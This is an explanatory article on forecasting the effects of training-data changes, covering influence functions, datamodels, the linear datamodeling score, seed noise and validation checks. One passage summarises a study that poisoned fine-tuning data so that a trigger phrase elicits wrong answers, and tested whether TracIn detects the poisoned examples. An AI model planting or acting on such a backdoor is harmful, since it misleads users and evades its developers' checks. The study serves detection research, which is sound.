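# Forecasting the Effects of Training-Data Changes with Influence Functions and Datamodels

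## What it means to forecast the effect of a data change

Training-data attribution estimates how much each training example, or group of examples, affects a chosen output of the trained model. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) uses the usual definition of this effect, which is how the output would change if someone removed an example or gave it a different weight. Suppose a developer has 10,000 question-and-answer pairs for adapting a language model to customer support, and plans to drop 200 of them because they look careless. Retraining takes time and money, so the developer would like to know beforehand how the model's answers will change. How accurately anyone can predict this depends a good deal on exactly how the question is defined.

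### Parameters, training and chance

A language model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. A large model has billions of them, and training chooses their values. A loss function measures how badly the model does on an example. For text, the loss is usually low when the model gave high probability to the words that came next. The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss would change as each parameter changed slightly. Each training step computes the average gradient over a small batch of examples and moves the parameters a short way in the direction that lowers the loss.

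Developers usually pretrain a language model on a huge body of general text, then fine-tune it on a much smaller set chosen for some purpose. To save computation, many fine-tune with a low-rank method, most commonly LoRA, which freezes the pretrained parameters and learns corrections to some of the model's matrices. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices, so a rank-16 correction to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 131,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million. The developer's 200 examples can affect only the fine-tuning stage, which makes the forecast easier than one about pretraining data.

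The result of training also depends on chance. The computer draws starting parameters at random (in fine-tuning, most of them come from pretraining) and shuffles the order of the data. A number called the seed determines these random choices. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) measured the effect of chance on image classifiers, where random alterations of the pictures add a third source. Over 4,000 runs of 64 passes through the data, test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.158 percentage points when only the starting parameters varied and 0.160 when everything varied. Fixing some of the sources while leaving one free therefore barely reduces the variation. In another comparison, pairs of runs with different seeds disagreed on about 8.5% of their predictions. Particular answers, which the developer asked about, thus vary much more from run to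 run than overall accuracy does.

### From data weights to a measured quantity

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, put the problem in a notation that suits every case below. Number the examples in a pool from 1 to $n$ and give each one a weight $w_i$, which multiplies that example's loss during training. A weight of 1 means ordinary inclusion, 0 means absence, and 0.5 means half strength. The full list of weights, $w$, then describes a dataset. A learning algorithm $\mathcal{A}$, which covers the architecture, the optimiser and everything else except the data, turns $w$ into trained parameters. A measurement $\phi$ turns those parameters into a single number, the measured quantity. Putting the two together gives

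$$f(w) = \phi(\mathcal{A}(w)).$$

The developer's $w$ has 10,000 entries, all currently equal to 1, and the developer plans to set 200 of them to 0. Computing $f$ at the new $w$ requires retraining the model. A forecast is a second function, $\hat f$, that approximates $f$ and takes little compute to evaluate.

Forecasting how the answers will change requires choosing a quantity $\phi$ to measure. It could be the loss on one test question, the model's raw score for the right answer (its logit), or an average over several hundred questions. The choice can matter a lot. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, on 5,000 science questions, 500 of which they had poisoned so that a trigger phrase produced a wrong answer in certain contexts. To find the poisoned questions, they used TracIn, an attribution method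 that adds up products of gradients over saved stages of training. Using the answer's logit as $\phi$, TracIn scored 0.872 on a scale where 1 is perfect and random selection gets about 0.1. Using the loss averaged over the whole response, it scored 0.481. Most of a response is explanation, so averaging over it probably obscures the effect on the one token that the poison changes.

Chance then forces another decision. If the seed is free, $f(w)$ is a random quantity, and Ilyas and Engstrom split the expected squared error of any forecast into two parts:

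$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f(w)-f(w))^2\big] = \big(\hat f(w)-\mathbb{E}[f(w)]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}[f(w)].$$

A better method can shrink the first term, but the second comes from the seed, so no method that looks only at the data can shrink it. The best such a method can do is forecast the average over many runs. Alternatively, we can fix the starting parameters, the data order and every other random choice, so that the same $w$ always yields the same model and the second term is zero. This is a single-model forecast, the setting that *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) uses.

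A single-model forecast may hold only for its own run. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, trained small language models from scratch on web text mixed with synthetic arithmetic and scored individual blocks of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) by their effect on held-out problems. When they changed the seed, the batch size or the optimiser, the new ranking of the same blocks barely correlated with the old one (−0.01 to 0.09). Patterns across whole data families, such as worked examples or bare arithmetic facts, did carry over. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found similar stability for broad domains of pretraining text, except in one run whose training had gone badly wrong. So a developer planning to retrain with a new seed should want a forecast of the average across runs and be wary of any list of the particular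 examples that mattered.

In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) argue for forecasting the whole distribution of outcomes across seeds, rather than only the average. In a small regression problem, they found that removing one training point moved the average prediction only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run.

### Removing, reweighting, adding and rewriting

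The weights can describe all four kinds of data change. Removing an example changes $w_i$ from 1 to 0, and reweighting changes it to any other value. Adding an example raises its weight from 0 to 1, so the example must already be in the pool with weight 0. Rewriting an example lowers the old version's weight from 1 to 0 and raises the new version's weight from 0 to 1.

A toy case shows why these questions have different answers. Suppose the training data are the numbers 2, 4, 4 and 10, and the model's only parameter is their weighted average, which is 5. This parameter is also the measured quantity.

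| Change | New average | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 10 | 3.33 | −1.67 |
| Double the weight of the 10 | 6 | +1 |
| Add a new example, 0 | 4 | −1 |
| Rewrite the 10 as 4 | 3.5 | −1.5 |
| Rewrite the 10 as 0 | 2.5 | −2.5 |

At the starting point, the average rises by 1.25 per unit of weight on the 10. Extending that slope in a straight line predicts a change of −1.25 for removing the 10, which is a quarter too small, and +1.25 for doubling its weight, which is a quarter too large. With 10,000 numbers instead of four, the error would nearly vanish because each number would hold a tiny share of the total weight, but this is not guaranteed for neural networks.

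Li and colleagues ranked training examples by the effect of removing them and by the effect of giving them extra weight, using a logistic regression on 20,000 small pictures of clothing. They compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Agreement was 0.98 for the smallest extra weight and fell to 0.77 for the largest. Approximation error cannot explain the gap, because the model was simple enough to compute both effects exactly. On a small convolutional network (a standard kind of image model), agreement was near zero, at −0.05 and 0.06. This result should be read with caution, because the two methods agreed on the sign of an example's effect in only 5% to 11% of cases, far below the 50% expected by chance. One possible explanation is that all the re-optimised models drifted in the same way, by enough to hide the effect of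 any single example.

Rewriting training examples can have a much larger effect than removing them. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) studied image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small labelled photographs. For half of the test images, they could make models give a wrong answer by removing fewer than 200 well-chosen training images, or by putting false labels on 35. False labels have a larger effect because they add contrary evidence as well as taking evidence away.

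The effects of small changes to single examples also don't determine the effect of removing a whole group. In an experiment by Lee and colleagues, blocks of worked examples were heavily over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful 5%, and their average score was close to zero. Despite the near-zero average, when the researchers deleted all the worked examples and continued training for eight passes through the data, the model solved 0 of 200 held-out problems, compared with 148 when they deleted the same number of blocks at random. Part of this drop may be due to format, because the worked examples were laid out like the test.

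### The leave-one-out effect and its cost

The simplest data change is the removal of one example. Its leave-one-out effect is the resulting change in the measured quantity after training again:

$$f(\mathbf{1}-\mathbf{e}_i) - f(\mathbf{1}),$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is the list of weights with every example included and $\mathbf{e}_i$ is 1 for example $i$ and 0 elsewhere. Some authors subtract the other way round, Mlodozeniec and colleagues among them, so the sign of a published score needs checking before use.

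Measuring this for every example takes $n+1$ training runs, and one seed is seldom enough. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) observes that a single example has a small effect in larger datasets, which training noise can easily hide. *LoRIF* (2026) measured the effects of just 50 examples on GPT2-small, a language model tiny by present standards, with a training set of only 1,024 text sequences. Each full-data run shared its starting parameters and batches with the 50 runs matched to it, and the study averaged the measurements over 50 seeds. This took 2,550 training runs, and covering all 1,024 sequences in the same way would have taken 51,250.

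Even with fast training, it is impractical to test every data change by retraining. Ilyas, Park and their co-authors reduced the time to train one CIFAR-10 model on half the images to 17 seconds on a single graphics processor. At that speed, leaving out each of the 50,000 images in turn would still take almost ten days for one seed. Those runs also wouldn't tell the developer what happens when 200 examples are removed together, as planned. If two examples provide the same information, removing both may have a large effect even though removing either one alone has none. There are more than $10^{400}$ ways to choose 200 examples from 10,000, so the developer can't try them all.

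### Explaining an output and forecasting a model

Much of the literature starts by trying to explain a prediction that an existing model has already made. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) begin with why a system made its prediction, then ask what would have happened if a training point had been missing or had slightly different values. Forecasting is a small extension of that question. *TRAK* (2023) makes this extension explicit, arguing that a method that really measures the importance of examples should also predict how outputs change when someone alters the training set. It notes that most methods treat a group's importance as the sum of its members' scores, so any such method can forecast the effect of changing a group by adding up those scores.

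Explanation and forecasting are still different tasks. A user who wants an explanation may be satisfied with a few plausible examples at the top of a list, even if the scores have no meaningful scale. A forecast has to account for all 200 removals, including those with tiny effects, and it can get the size of the effects wrong as well as their order. The tasks also differ when the data contains duplicates. If ten near-identical pairs taught the model to offer refunds, each is a fair part of the explanation, but removing any one would probably change nothing. The ICML 2024 tutorial *Data Attribution at Scale* calls the forecasting task "predictive data attribution" and links it to an old problem in statistics, refitting a model under new weights.

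### From robust statistics to neural networks

Statisticians were leaving out one observation at a time by the middle of the twentieth century, mainly to judge how far they could trust an estimate. In *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, Hampel (1974) used what is essentially the first derivative of an estimator with respect to the data to study robustness, or whether a little contamination could move an estimate far from where it should be. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, gave practitioners a measure of how much each data point contributes to a fitted regression. By 1986, there was a body of work on deleting cases and another on perturbing their weights, a precursor of $w$. Cook (1986) doubted that Hampel's curve was the right foundation for this work and thought it might hinder more than help.

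Koh and Liang applied the idea to neural networks in 2017. Their influence function is the rate at which the measured quantity changes as an example's weight changes slightly. They showed how to approximate it from a trained model's gradients and curvature, without retraining. To estimate the effect of rewriting an example, they subtracted the old version's influence from the new version's. In *A Survey of Data Attribution*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) credit Koh and Liang's paper with starting the current surge of methods.

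*Datamodels* took a more direct approach five years later. Ilyas, Park and their co-authors trained hundreds of thousands of image classifiers on random subsets of the data, then fitted a linear function that predicts the measured quantity from which examples were included. The function forecasts the average over training runs for any subset of the original pool. It has no coefficients for examples outside that pool, so it cannot by itself forecast the effect of adding new examples or rewriting existing ones.

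### Why forecasts are wanted

Forecasts are useful in practice because training is expensive. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, point out that this expense makes it hard to establish how a data change affects a large model, so developers extrapolate from small, cheap ones. A trustworthy forecast would let them compare many candidate datasets and pay for only one training run. Forecasting could also matter for safety. The report *Training Data Attribution* examines whether training data attribution could become efficient and accurate enough for the largest language models, with the aim of reducing extreme risks from AI.

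Forecasts also test whether researchers understand what training does. Researchers can predict how much less a model will flatter its users after a given 2% of the data is removed, then retrain it and see whether they were wrong. Explaining why an existing model flatters its users is a weaker test, because almost any explanation can be made to fit. Still, a successful forecast is weaker evidence than a failed one, because a datamodel can predict accurately without showing why an example matters. Its only input is which examples were present, not what they contain.

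## Checking forecasts against retrained models

The direct way to check a forecast is to make the data change, retrain the model and compare its behaviour with the forecast. A developer can't do this for every change worth considering, but can test the method on a sample of them. Researchers usually sample the changes at random and summarise the comparison in one number, the linear datamodeling score (LDS).

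### The linear datamodeling score

*TRAK* introduced the LDS under that name, and the basic procedure is short:

1. Draw $M$ random subsets of the training set, all of the same size. Many studies keep half of the data.
2. Train a model on each subset and record the measured quantity, such as the loss on one test question.
3. Predict the same quantity for each subset by adding up the influence scores of the examples in it.
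4. Rank the subsets by predicted value and by actual value, and compute the correlation between the two rankings.

A method's overall score is the average over many test questions. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) describes a common way of dealing with chance: train on each subset $R$ times with different seeds and average the results before ranking them, which takes $MR$ training runs in all. In symbols, for one test question,

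$$\mathrm{LDS} = \rho\Big(\big(\textstyle\sum_{i\in S_j}\tau_i\big)_{j=1}^{M},\ \big(\bar f(S_j)\big)_{j=1}^{M}\Big),$$

where $\tau_i$ is the influence score of example $i$, $\bar f(S_j)$ is the average result of training on subset $S_j$, and $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation. This is 1 when the two orders match, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

Here is an invented case with five subsets. The last column is for later.

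| Subset | Predicted loss (rank) | Actual loss (rank) | Stretched prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 (1) | 0.48 (1) | 0.07 |
| B | 0.52 (2) | 0.55 (3) | 0.27 |
| C | 0.55 (3) | 0.53 (2) | 0.57 |
| D | 0.57 (4) | 0.60 (4) | 0.77 |
| E | 0.60 (5) | 0.66 (5) | 1.07 |

Only B and C are in the wrong order. Each is off by one rank, so the squared differences in rank sum to 2, and Spearman's formula gives

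$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{5 \times (5^2 - 1)} = 0.9.$$

A score of 0.9 from five subsets would be weak evidence that the forecasts are accurate. Of the 120 ways to order five subsets, five score 0.9 or higher, so random guessing would do this well about 4% of the time. *TRAK* puts the number of retrained models needed in practice at 100 to 500, as long as the score is averaged over enough test examples. Small samples also bias the score, usually towards zero. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) corrects for this bias on CIFAR-10 and estimates the score as accurately from 32 subsets as the ordinary formula does from 96.

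Retraining the models takes a lot of compute, but researchers can test any number of attribution methods against the same set. Vary and his co-authors released results from 12,000 training runs, covering 300 subsets of CIFAR-10 with 40 seeds each.

### Order and size

The last column of the table stretches the predictions tenfold around their mean of 0.548. This preserves their order, so the LDS is still 0.9, but the average error grows from 0.03 to 0.26. The stretched predictions span one unit of loss, while the actual losses span 0.18. A high LDS therefore doesn't show that the predicted sizes are right.

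Ilyas and Engstrom found that the predictions of two well-known methods, TRAK and EK-FAC, were not even of the right order of magnitude, and had to rescale them to fit them on the same plot as the actual losses. The LDS also can't reveal an error that all the subsets share, because it only compares the subsets with one another. Adding 0.3 to every prediction would leave the LDS unchanged, but that error would matter a lot to a developer who wants to know whether the new model will be better than the current one. The developer should therefore also check the error in the original units and compare it with the error from predicting no change.

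In other cases the LDS is too harsh. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four groups of training data, where the model succeeds only if it has at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4. The paper scores each group by its Shapley value, its average contribution over all the orders in which the groups could be added. By symmetry every group scores 1/4, so the prediction for every pair of groups, the sum of their scores, is 1/2, although four of the six pairs succeed and two fail. The LDS is undefined because identical predictions can't be ranked, even though every score is a correct Shapley value. A function that predicted the result for each pair directly would make no mistakes.

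The same loss occurred in their experiments. On a small reasoning task with eight groups, one nonlinear datamodel had a rank correlation of 0.74 when it predicted each subset directly and 0.39 when they reduced it to one score per group. A low LDS may therefore come from adding up the scores, so testing a nonlinear datamodel on its direct predictions is worthwhile.

### How chance limits the score

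A better method can reduce a forecast's error, except for the part that comes from the random seed used in retraining. This seed noise affects every retrained model in the test, so even a perfect forecast of the average result across seeds won't correlate perfectly with the measured results.

Vary and colleagues work out the limit using $\lambda$, the variance caused by the seed divided by the variance caused by the choice of subset. Averaging $R$ runs per subset divides the noise variance by $R$. The noise is unrelated to the forecast, so it leaves their covariance alone and only inflates the variance of the results. This gives

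$$\text{observed correlation} = \frac{\text{true correlation}}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}.$$

A perfect forecast has a true correlation of 1. If seed noise has three times the variance caused by the data, and each subset is trained on once, the observed correlation is $1/\sqrt{4} = 0.5$. Averaging nine runs per subset raises it to $1/\sqrt{1+3/9}$, or about 0.87. These are Pearson correlations, which use the values themselves. If predictions and results are jointly normal, the rank correlations are slightly lower, at 0.48 and 0.86.

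The cap differs a lot between benchmarks. With half the data left out, the median estimate of $\lambda$ was 3.43 for image classifiers trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, 0.39 for GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, and 0.19 for BERT fine-tuned to judge whether a sentence answers a question. Fine-tuned models probably vary less because every run starts from the same pretrained parameters. With one run per subset, the caps would be about 0.48, 0.85 and 0.92, so a score of 0.45 would be close to the best possible for the image classifiers but mediocre for BERT.

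The cap should also fall as the data change gets smaller. If the effects of examples add up, removing a random fraction $p$ of the data causes variance proportional to $p(1-p)$. The developer's plan to drop 200 of 10,000 examples is a 2% change, and the variance at 2% is about 13 times smaller than at 50%. In a rough calculation with the same seed noise, BERT's $\lambda$ would rise from 0.19 to about 2.4, and its one-run cap would drop from 0.92 to 0.54.

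Averaging more runs per subset raises the cap that seed noise puts on the score, but a fixed budget then covers fewer subsets. Estimating the seed noise from as few as two runs per subset and correcting for it takes less compute. On CIFAR-10, this left substantially less bias than averaging 20 runs per subset without the correction. The corrected score measures how well a method forecasts the average across seeds, but any particular retrained model remains just as hard to predict.

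### One run or the average of many

A single-model forecast has no such cap, because the seed is fixed. It suits questions about one existing model. For example, if a company's support model has promised a customer a refund, the company may want to know whether this model would have done so without the 200 careless examples. A developer choosing between datasets for the next model needs a forecast of the average instead.

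Ilyas and Engstrom point out that a perfect single-model method can also forecast the average perfectly, by repeating the method over many seeds and averaging its forecasts. But a forecast that is right about the average can still be wrong about every individual run. In a single-model test, all the subsets share one seed, so any effect of the seed that is equal for all of them doesn't change their ranking. The seed can also change how the model responds to particular data, however, and a forecast of the average can't capture that. Some of the gap between single-model methods such as MAGIC and older methods may come from this difference in what they forecast.

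Checking a single-model forecast takes two runs that are identical except for the data change. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) compared such pairs in pretraining runs of 9,536 steps. The only change was an added 194-token passage, which took up one of the 256 rows in the batch at step 200. Digital fingerprints of the parameters confirmed that the two runs in each pair were identical at step 199, even on different machines. Training was deterministic after that, so later differences came from the passage. The experiment used eight seeds because one pair can't show what would happen with another seed.

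Removing an example also requires care, because if all the later examples move up a place, every following batch changes too, which is almost like changing the seed. The leave-one-out runs in *LoRIF* avoided this by leaving the affected batch with seven examples instead of eight and keeping the other batches unchanged.

### What other checks miss

Retraining on hundreds of subsets is impractical for large models, and researchers have several cheaper or more focused checks.

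| Check | Retraining needed | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the top-ranked examples | At least one run per ranking | Sizes of effects and the rest of the ranking |
| Compare with random removal | Extra runs for the control | How far the ranking is from the best possible |
| Retrieve known relevant documents | None | Whether removing them would change the model |
| Take one extra training step | None | Effects of removing data from the whole run |
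| Unlearn the examples | None | Whether retraining would give the same result |

Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining tests whether those examples matter. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) describes one version, the brittleness test, which counts how many top-ranked examples must be removed before a prediction flips. *LoRIF* ran a removal test with GPT2-small on 232,585 blocks of Wikipedia text. Deleting the top-ranked quarter raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts a passage, by 13.1 with LoRIF's own ranking and by 12.7 with the ranking from LoGRA, a rival method. These increases overstate the importance of the deleted text, because making the same number of passes through less data also means fewer training steps.

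The comparison between the two rankings is fair because both deletions were the same size, but it covers only ten test passages. Its result agrees with other checks, in which *LoRIF*'s method also had the higher LDS (0.34 against 0.31) and the higher rank correlation with measured leave-one-out effects (0.40 against 0.36).

Deleting the same number of random examples controls for the lost training steps. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) uses this control when removing between 50 and 300 blocks of text. It ranks the blocks by their total effect on 50 validation blocks and measures perplexity on the same 50. This is a reasonable test of a forecast about those 50 blocks, but it doesn't show that the removal would affect other text in the same way. Random removal is also a weak baseline. For an image classifier, removing training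 images of the same class as the test image would probably have a larger effect than removing random ones. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) allows removals only from the test example's own class, to offset the bias of some methods towards examples of that class.

Retrieval checks need no retraining on altered data. Researchers fine-tune a model on documents containing invented facts, ask about one of the facts, and check whether the attribution method ranks the right documents at the top. *Bergson* (2026), a software library for data attribution, includes such a test for models too large to retrain many times. However, finding the documents that contain a fact is different from predicting what would happen without them. In one task from *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 as the number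 of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, while BM25, which matches words without using the model, did well throughout. Because the 50 documents duplicate one another, a low score for each could be a correct forecast of the effect of removing it alone.

An example can also be influential without looking relevant. *Under the Influence* (2026) found that high-scoring pretraining examples were relevant on average but didn't always have the property under study. When a high-scoring example looks irrelevant, inspecting it can't show whether the method made a mistake or the example matters for an unexpected reason.

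*LoRIF* relied on a test called tail-patch for models of 7 and 70 billion parameters. The test gives the finished model one more training step on the top-ranked examples and checks whether the answer in question becomes more likely. This measures the effect of adding data at the end of training, which may differ from the effect of leaving it out from the start.

Unlearning tries to erase examples from a finished model, often by training it to do worse on them. *Training Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2023) uses unlearning to simulate leave-one-out retraining, but calls retraining from scratch the most foolproof method. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) found that unlearning with only the examples to be forgotten has a serious problem, because the results depend heavily on the order in which the model learned its training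 data. They fine-tuned language models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on the same four datasets in different orders, then applied the same unlearning procedure to one of the datasets. Models usually forgot that dataset most slowly if they had learned it last.

They also proved, for a simple linear model, that two models trained in opposite orders move apart exponentially during this kind of unlearning, so they can't both match the same retrained model. The result doesn't cover methods that also use the retained data. Still, anyone validating forecasts by unlearning should first check the unlearning against a few retraining runs.

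### Testing a planned change

Even a high LDS is weak evidence about the developer's plan, because random subsets rarely resemble a targeted change. A random 200 of the 10,000 examples would contain about four of the 200 careless ones. A random half would leave out about 100 of them, almost always between 80 and 120, so no subset in the test would come close to leaving out all 200.

This matters most when examples duplicate one another, as when ten near-identical answers teach the same refund policy. A random half of the data leaves out all ten about once in 1,000 draws, so a test with 100 subsets will probably not include a case where the model fails to learn the policy. Adding up scores could therefore give good forecasts throughout the test but a very poor one when someone removes all ten.

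Selecting examples by their scores also biases the forecast. Some of the top 200 rank highly only because the method overestimated their influence, so the forecast for removing them will tend to be too large. In a random subset, overestimates and underestimates mostly cancel out. Statisticians treat the two cases separately. *Robustness of OLS to sample removals* (2025) contrasts stability under random removals with the stricter requirement that a result survive the removal of any $k$ examples, including the worst possible choice.

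Random subsets are harder to test on in one respect, because small random changes have small effects that seed noise easily hides. A targeted removal may have an effect large enough to see with only a few runs. The developer could therefore test the method on groups that resemble the planned one, such as all the answers by one author or about one product, and check whether the predicted changes match the actual ones in both size and rank order.

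The predictions should be recorded before retraining starts. Attribution methods have many settings, and *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) warns that results can be sensitive to them. Someone who tries several settings and reports the one that best matches the retrained models has fitted the results instead of forecasting them. On one test question with 100 subsets, the LDS of a useless method has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so the best of 20 independent useless methods would score about 0.19 on average. The choice of measured quantity, test questions and scale gives just as much opportunity to select a favorable result.

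A developer with many subsets should choose settings on some and test on the others, as Heidari and colleagues do. *LoRIF* picked the 50 examples for its leave-one-out test before computing any scores, so the selection couldn't favour a method. With a single planned change, there are no other subsets to hold out, so the developer should write down the 200 examples, the measured quantity, the number of seeds and the predicted change before the first run.

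## Fitting a datamodel from many training runs

Retraining on random subsets can be used to make forecasts as well as test them. Ilyas and colleagues fitted their datamodels to the results of such runs. The method treats training as a black box, so it needs no gradients, but it needs a very large number of runs.

### The procedure

Each datamodel forecasts how a network will classify a single target image. To fit one, Ilyas and colleagues chose a subset fraction, the share of the training set used to train each network. At 50%, each network trained on a random 25,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. They then recorded each network's correct-class margin on the target image. This margin is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the wrong classes, so a positive margin means the network classified the image correctly.

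The last step was a linear regression from the list of included images to the margin. Take $m$ subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$ of $n$ training images, and let $z_{ji}$ be 1 if subset $j$ includes image $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. The regression finds the weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Big(\theta_0+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\theta_i z_{ji}-f(S_j)\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{n}|\theta_i|,$$

where $f(S_j)$ is the margin after training on $S_j$. The first part is the average squared error. The second is a penalty that sets many weights to exactly zero, a method known as the lasso. To forecast the effect of removing a group of images, one adds up their weights and reverses the sign.

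The penalty reflects an expectation that each prediction depends on only some of the training images. It also prevents overfitting, which is a serious problem with 50,000 weights and noisy margins. Without the penalty, a datamodel fitted to 300,000 networks had a larger error on new subsets than one fitted to 10,000 networks with a well-chosen penalty. The researchers set $\lambda$ separately for each target image, using held-out networks.

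They chose the margin because simpler quantities carry too little information. Over 30% of CIFAR-10 test images were classified correctly by every trained network or by none, so a regression on correctness would have nothing to fit for those images. They also trained 200 networks on one fixed subset and tested whether the run-to-run variation looked normal, as least squares ideally assumes. The margin passed this test, while correctness, the probability of the right class and the loss all failed it for almost every image.

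Evaluating a trained network takes little compute, so the same pool of networks can be used for every target image. The researchers fitted 60,000 CIFAR-10 datamodels this way, one for each training and test image. However, the datamodels share errors, because a network that happens to do well on one picture of a dog will probably do well on others.

These choices made the predictions much more accurate. An earlier estimator by Feldman and Zhang compares how often networks trained with and without a given example are right, which is nearly equivalent to an unpenalised regression on correctness. With 100,000 networks, its predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.053 with the actual outputs. Switching from correctness to margins raised this to 0.213, and adding the lasso raised it to 0.320.

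### Accuracy on new random subsets

The main CIFAR-10 experiment used 300,000 networks, each trained on 50% of the training set. Ilyas and colleagues then drew new subsets of the same size, trained 100 networks on each and averaged their margins. The correlation between predicted and average margins was above 0.99. They also trained 150,000 networks on 50% subsets of a set of 21,404 satellite images labelled by land use, and reported similar results.

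The 0.99 correlation is less impressive than it looks because it pools many target images, some much easier than others. A forecast that gave each image its usual margin, whatever the subset, might also correlate well. The rank correlation of 0.320 is a stricter test because it compares subsets for one image at a time. But it probably uses single runs, so seed noise limits how high it can go. If the noise was similar to what Vary and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10, the correlation with the average across seeds would be roughly 0.7. A datamodel fitted to all 300,000 networks should do somewhat better.

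### Accuracy on targeted removals

Ilyas and colleagues also tested their datamodels on targeted removals, which the datamodels had not been fitted to predict. For each of 300 CIFAR-10 test images and 100 satellite test images, they removed between 10 and 1,280 training images and averaged the results of 20 retrained networks per removal. They chose the training images to remove by highest or lowest datamodel weight, by similarity to the test image, or by one of two gradient-based attribution methods.

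The correlation between predicted and actual changes in margin was 0.96 for CIFAR-10 and 0.90 for the satellite images. This is strong evidence that the datamodels also predict the effects of targeted changes, although the wide range of removal sizes makes a high correlation easier to get.

They also searched for the smallest removal that would make networks misclassify a test image on average. They removed increasing numbers of the images with the highest weights, retrained each time, and estimated how many removals would bring the margin to zero. The first estimates were often too small, since only 67% of the test images were misclassified after removals of that size. Removing 20% more images than estimated raised this to 92%. The figure of fewer than 200 removals for half of the test images comes from this search. They also give it as 250 or fewer, possibly because of the added 20%. For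 a fifth of the test images, removing 40 training images was enough, while the best rival method needed more than 600. This experiment used the datamodel only to choose which images to remove, because retraining determined how many.

The researchers do not expect accurate predictions for every possible subset. They may have trained too few networks to find the best linear function, and the true relationship may not be linear. When they removed up to 10,240 images, a fifth of the dataset, the predictions became more scattered, though the overall correlation stayed high. Accuracy also dropped somewhat when they retrained with a different network, ResNet-18. The method gives a single number with no confidence interval, so a developer can't tell which predictions to trust.

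### Choosing the subset fraction

The subset fraction affects which relationships a datamodel can detect. This table gives the four fractions that Ilyas and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. The last column is a simple calculation of how often a random subset leaves out all five images in a particular group.

| Subset fraction | Networks trained | Test accuracy | All five left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,500,000 | 71.6% | 59% |
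| 20% | 750,000 | 81.6% | 33% |
| 50% | 300,000 | 89.6% | 3% |
| 75% | 600,000 | 91.8% | 0.1% |

For an ordinary picture of a plane against a blue sky, large subsets nearly always contain plenty of similar training pictures. The margin therefore hardly varies, and each similar picture gets a weight near zero, even if together they matter a lot. Small subsets sometimes lack most of the group, so the regression can detect the group's effect and divide it among the members. For an unusual picture that depends on two or three training images, larger subsets are better at isolating their effect, because small subsets nearly always lack at least one of them.

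A simulation supported this explanation. The researchers fit a linear regression to 125 data points with features of varying frequency, and forecast the effect of removing every point with a given feature. Larger fractions worked better for rare features and smaller fractions for common ones. On real images, too, each fraction worked better for some removals than for others. The researchers used 50% for the CIFAR-10 result above and 75% for the satellite images.

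The developer who plans to drop 200 of 10,000 examples will train on 98% of the data. A datamodel fitted on subsets containing 50% of the data would have to extrapolate to a training set almost twice as large. Because those subsets are all the same size, the regression can't measure the effect of size. Adding the same constant to every weight, and adjusting $\theta_0$ to match, would leave every fitted value unchanged. Only the penalty distinguishes these solutions, and it is lower for the one with many zero weights. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, this worked well enough that removing up to 2,560 images with zero weight had a negligible effect, as predicted.

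### Why a linear function works, and where it fails

It is surprising that a sum of weights can approximate the result of training a neural network, and Ilyas and colleagues said they had very little justification for it. Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, offered a partial explanation. They assumed that each example enters the subset independently with probability $p$, and they averaged the outcome over seeds. Any function of the subset can then be written as

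$$f(S)=\sum_{T}\hat f_T\prod_{i\in T}\frac{z_i-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}},$$

where $T$ runs over all groups of examples, including the empty group, and $z_i$ is 1 if $S$ includes example $i$. The empty group gives a constant, single examples give separate effects, and larger groups give interactions. The best linear datamodel keeps the constant and the separate effects. Its mean squared error is the sum of $\hat f_T^2$ over all groups of two or more. Without a penalty, each weight $\theta_i$ equals the average effect of adding example $i$ to a random subset, which may differ from its leave-one-out effect in the full dataset.

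Suppose two examples raise the margin from 0 to 1 only if both are present, and $p$ is one half. The best linear function has a constant of −1/4 and gives each example a weight of 1/2. It predicts −1/4 with neither example, 1/4 with one and 3/4 with both, so it is wrong by 1/4 in every case. It also predicts that removing one example from the pair will lower the margin by 1/2, when the real drop is 1.

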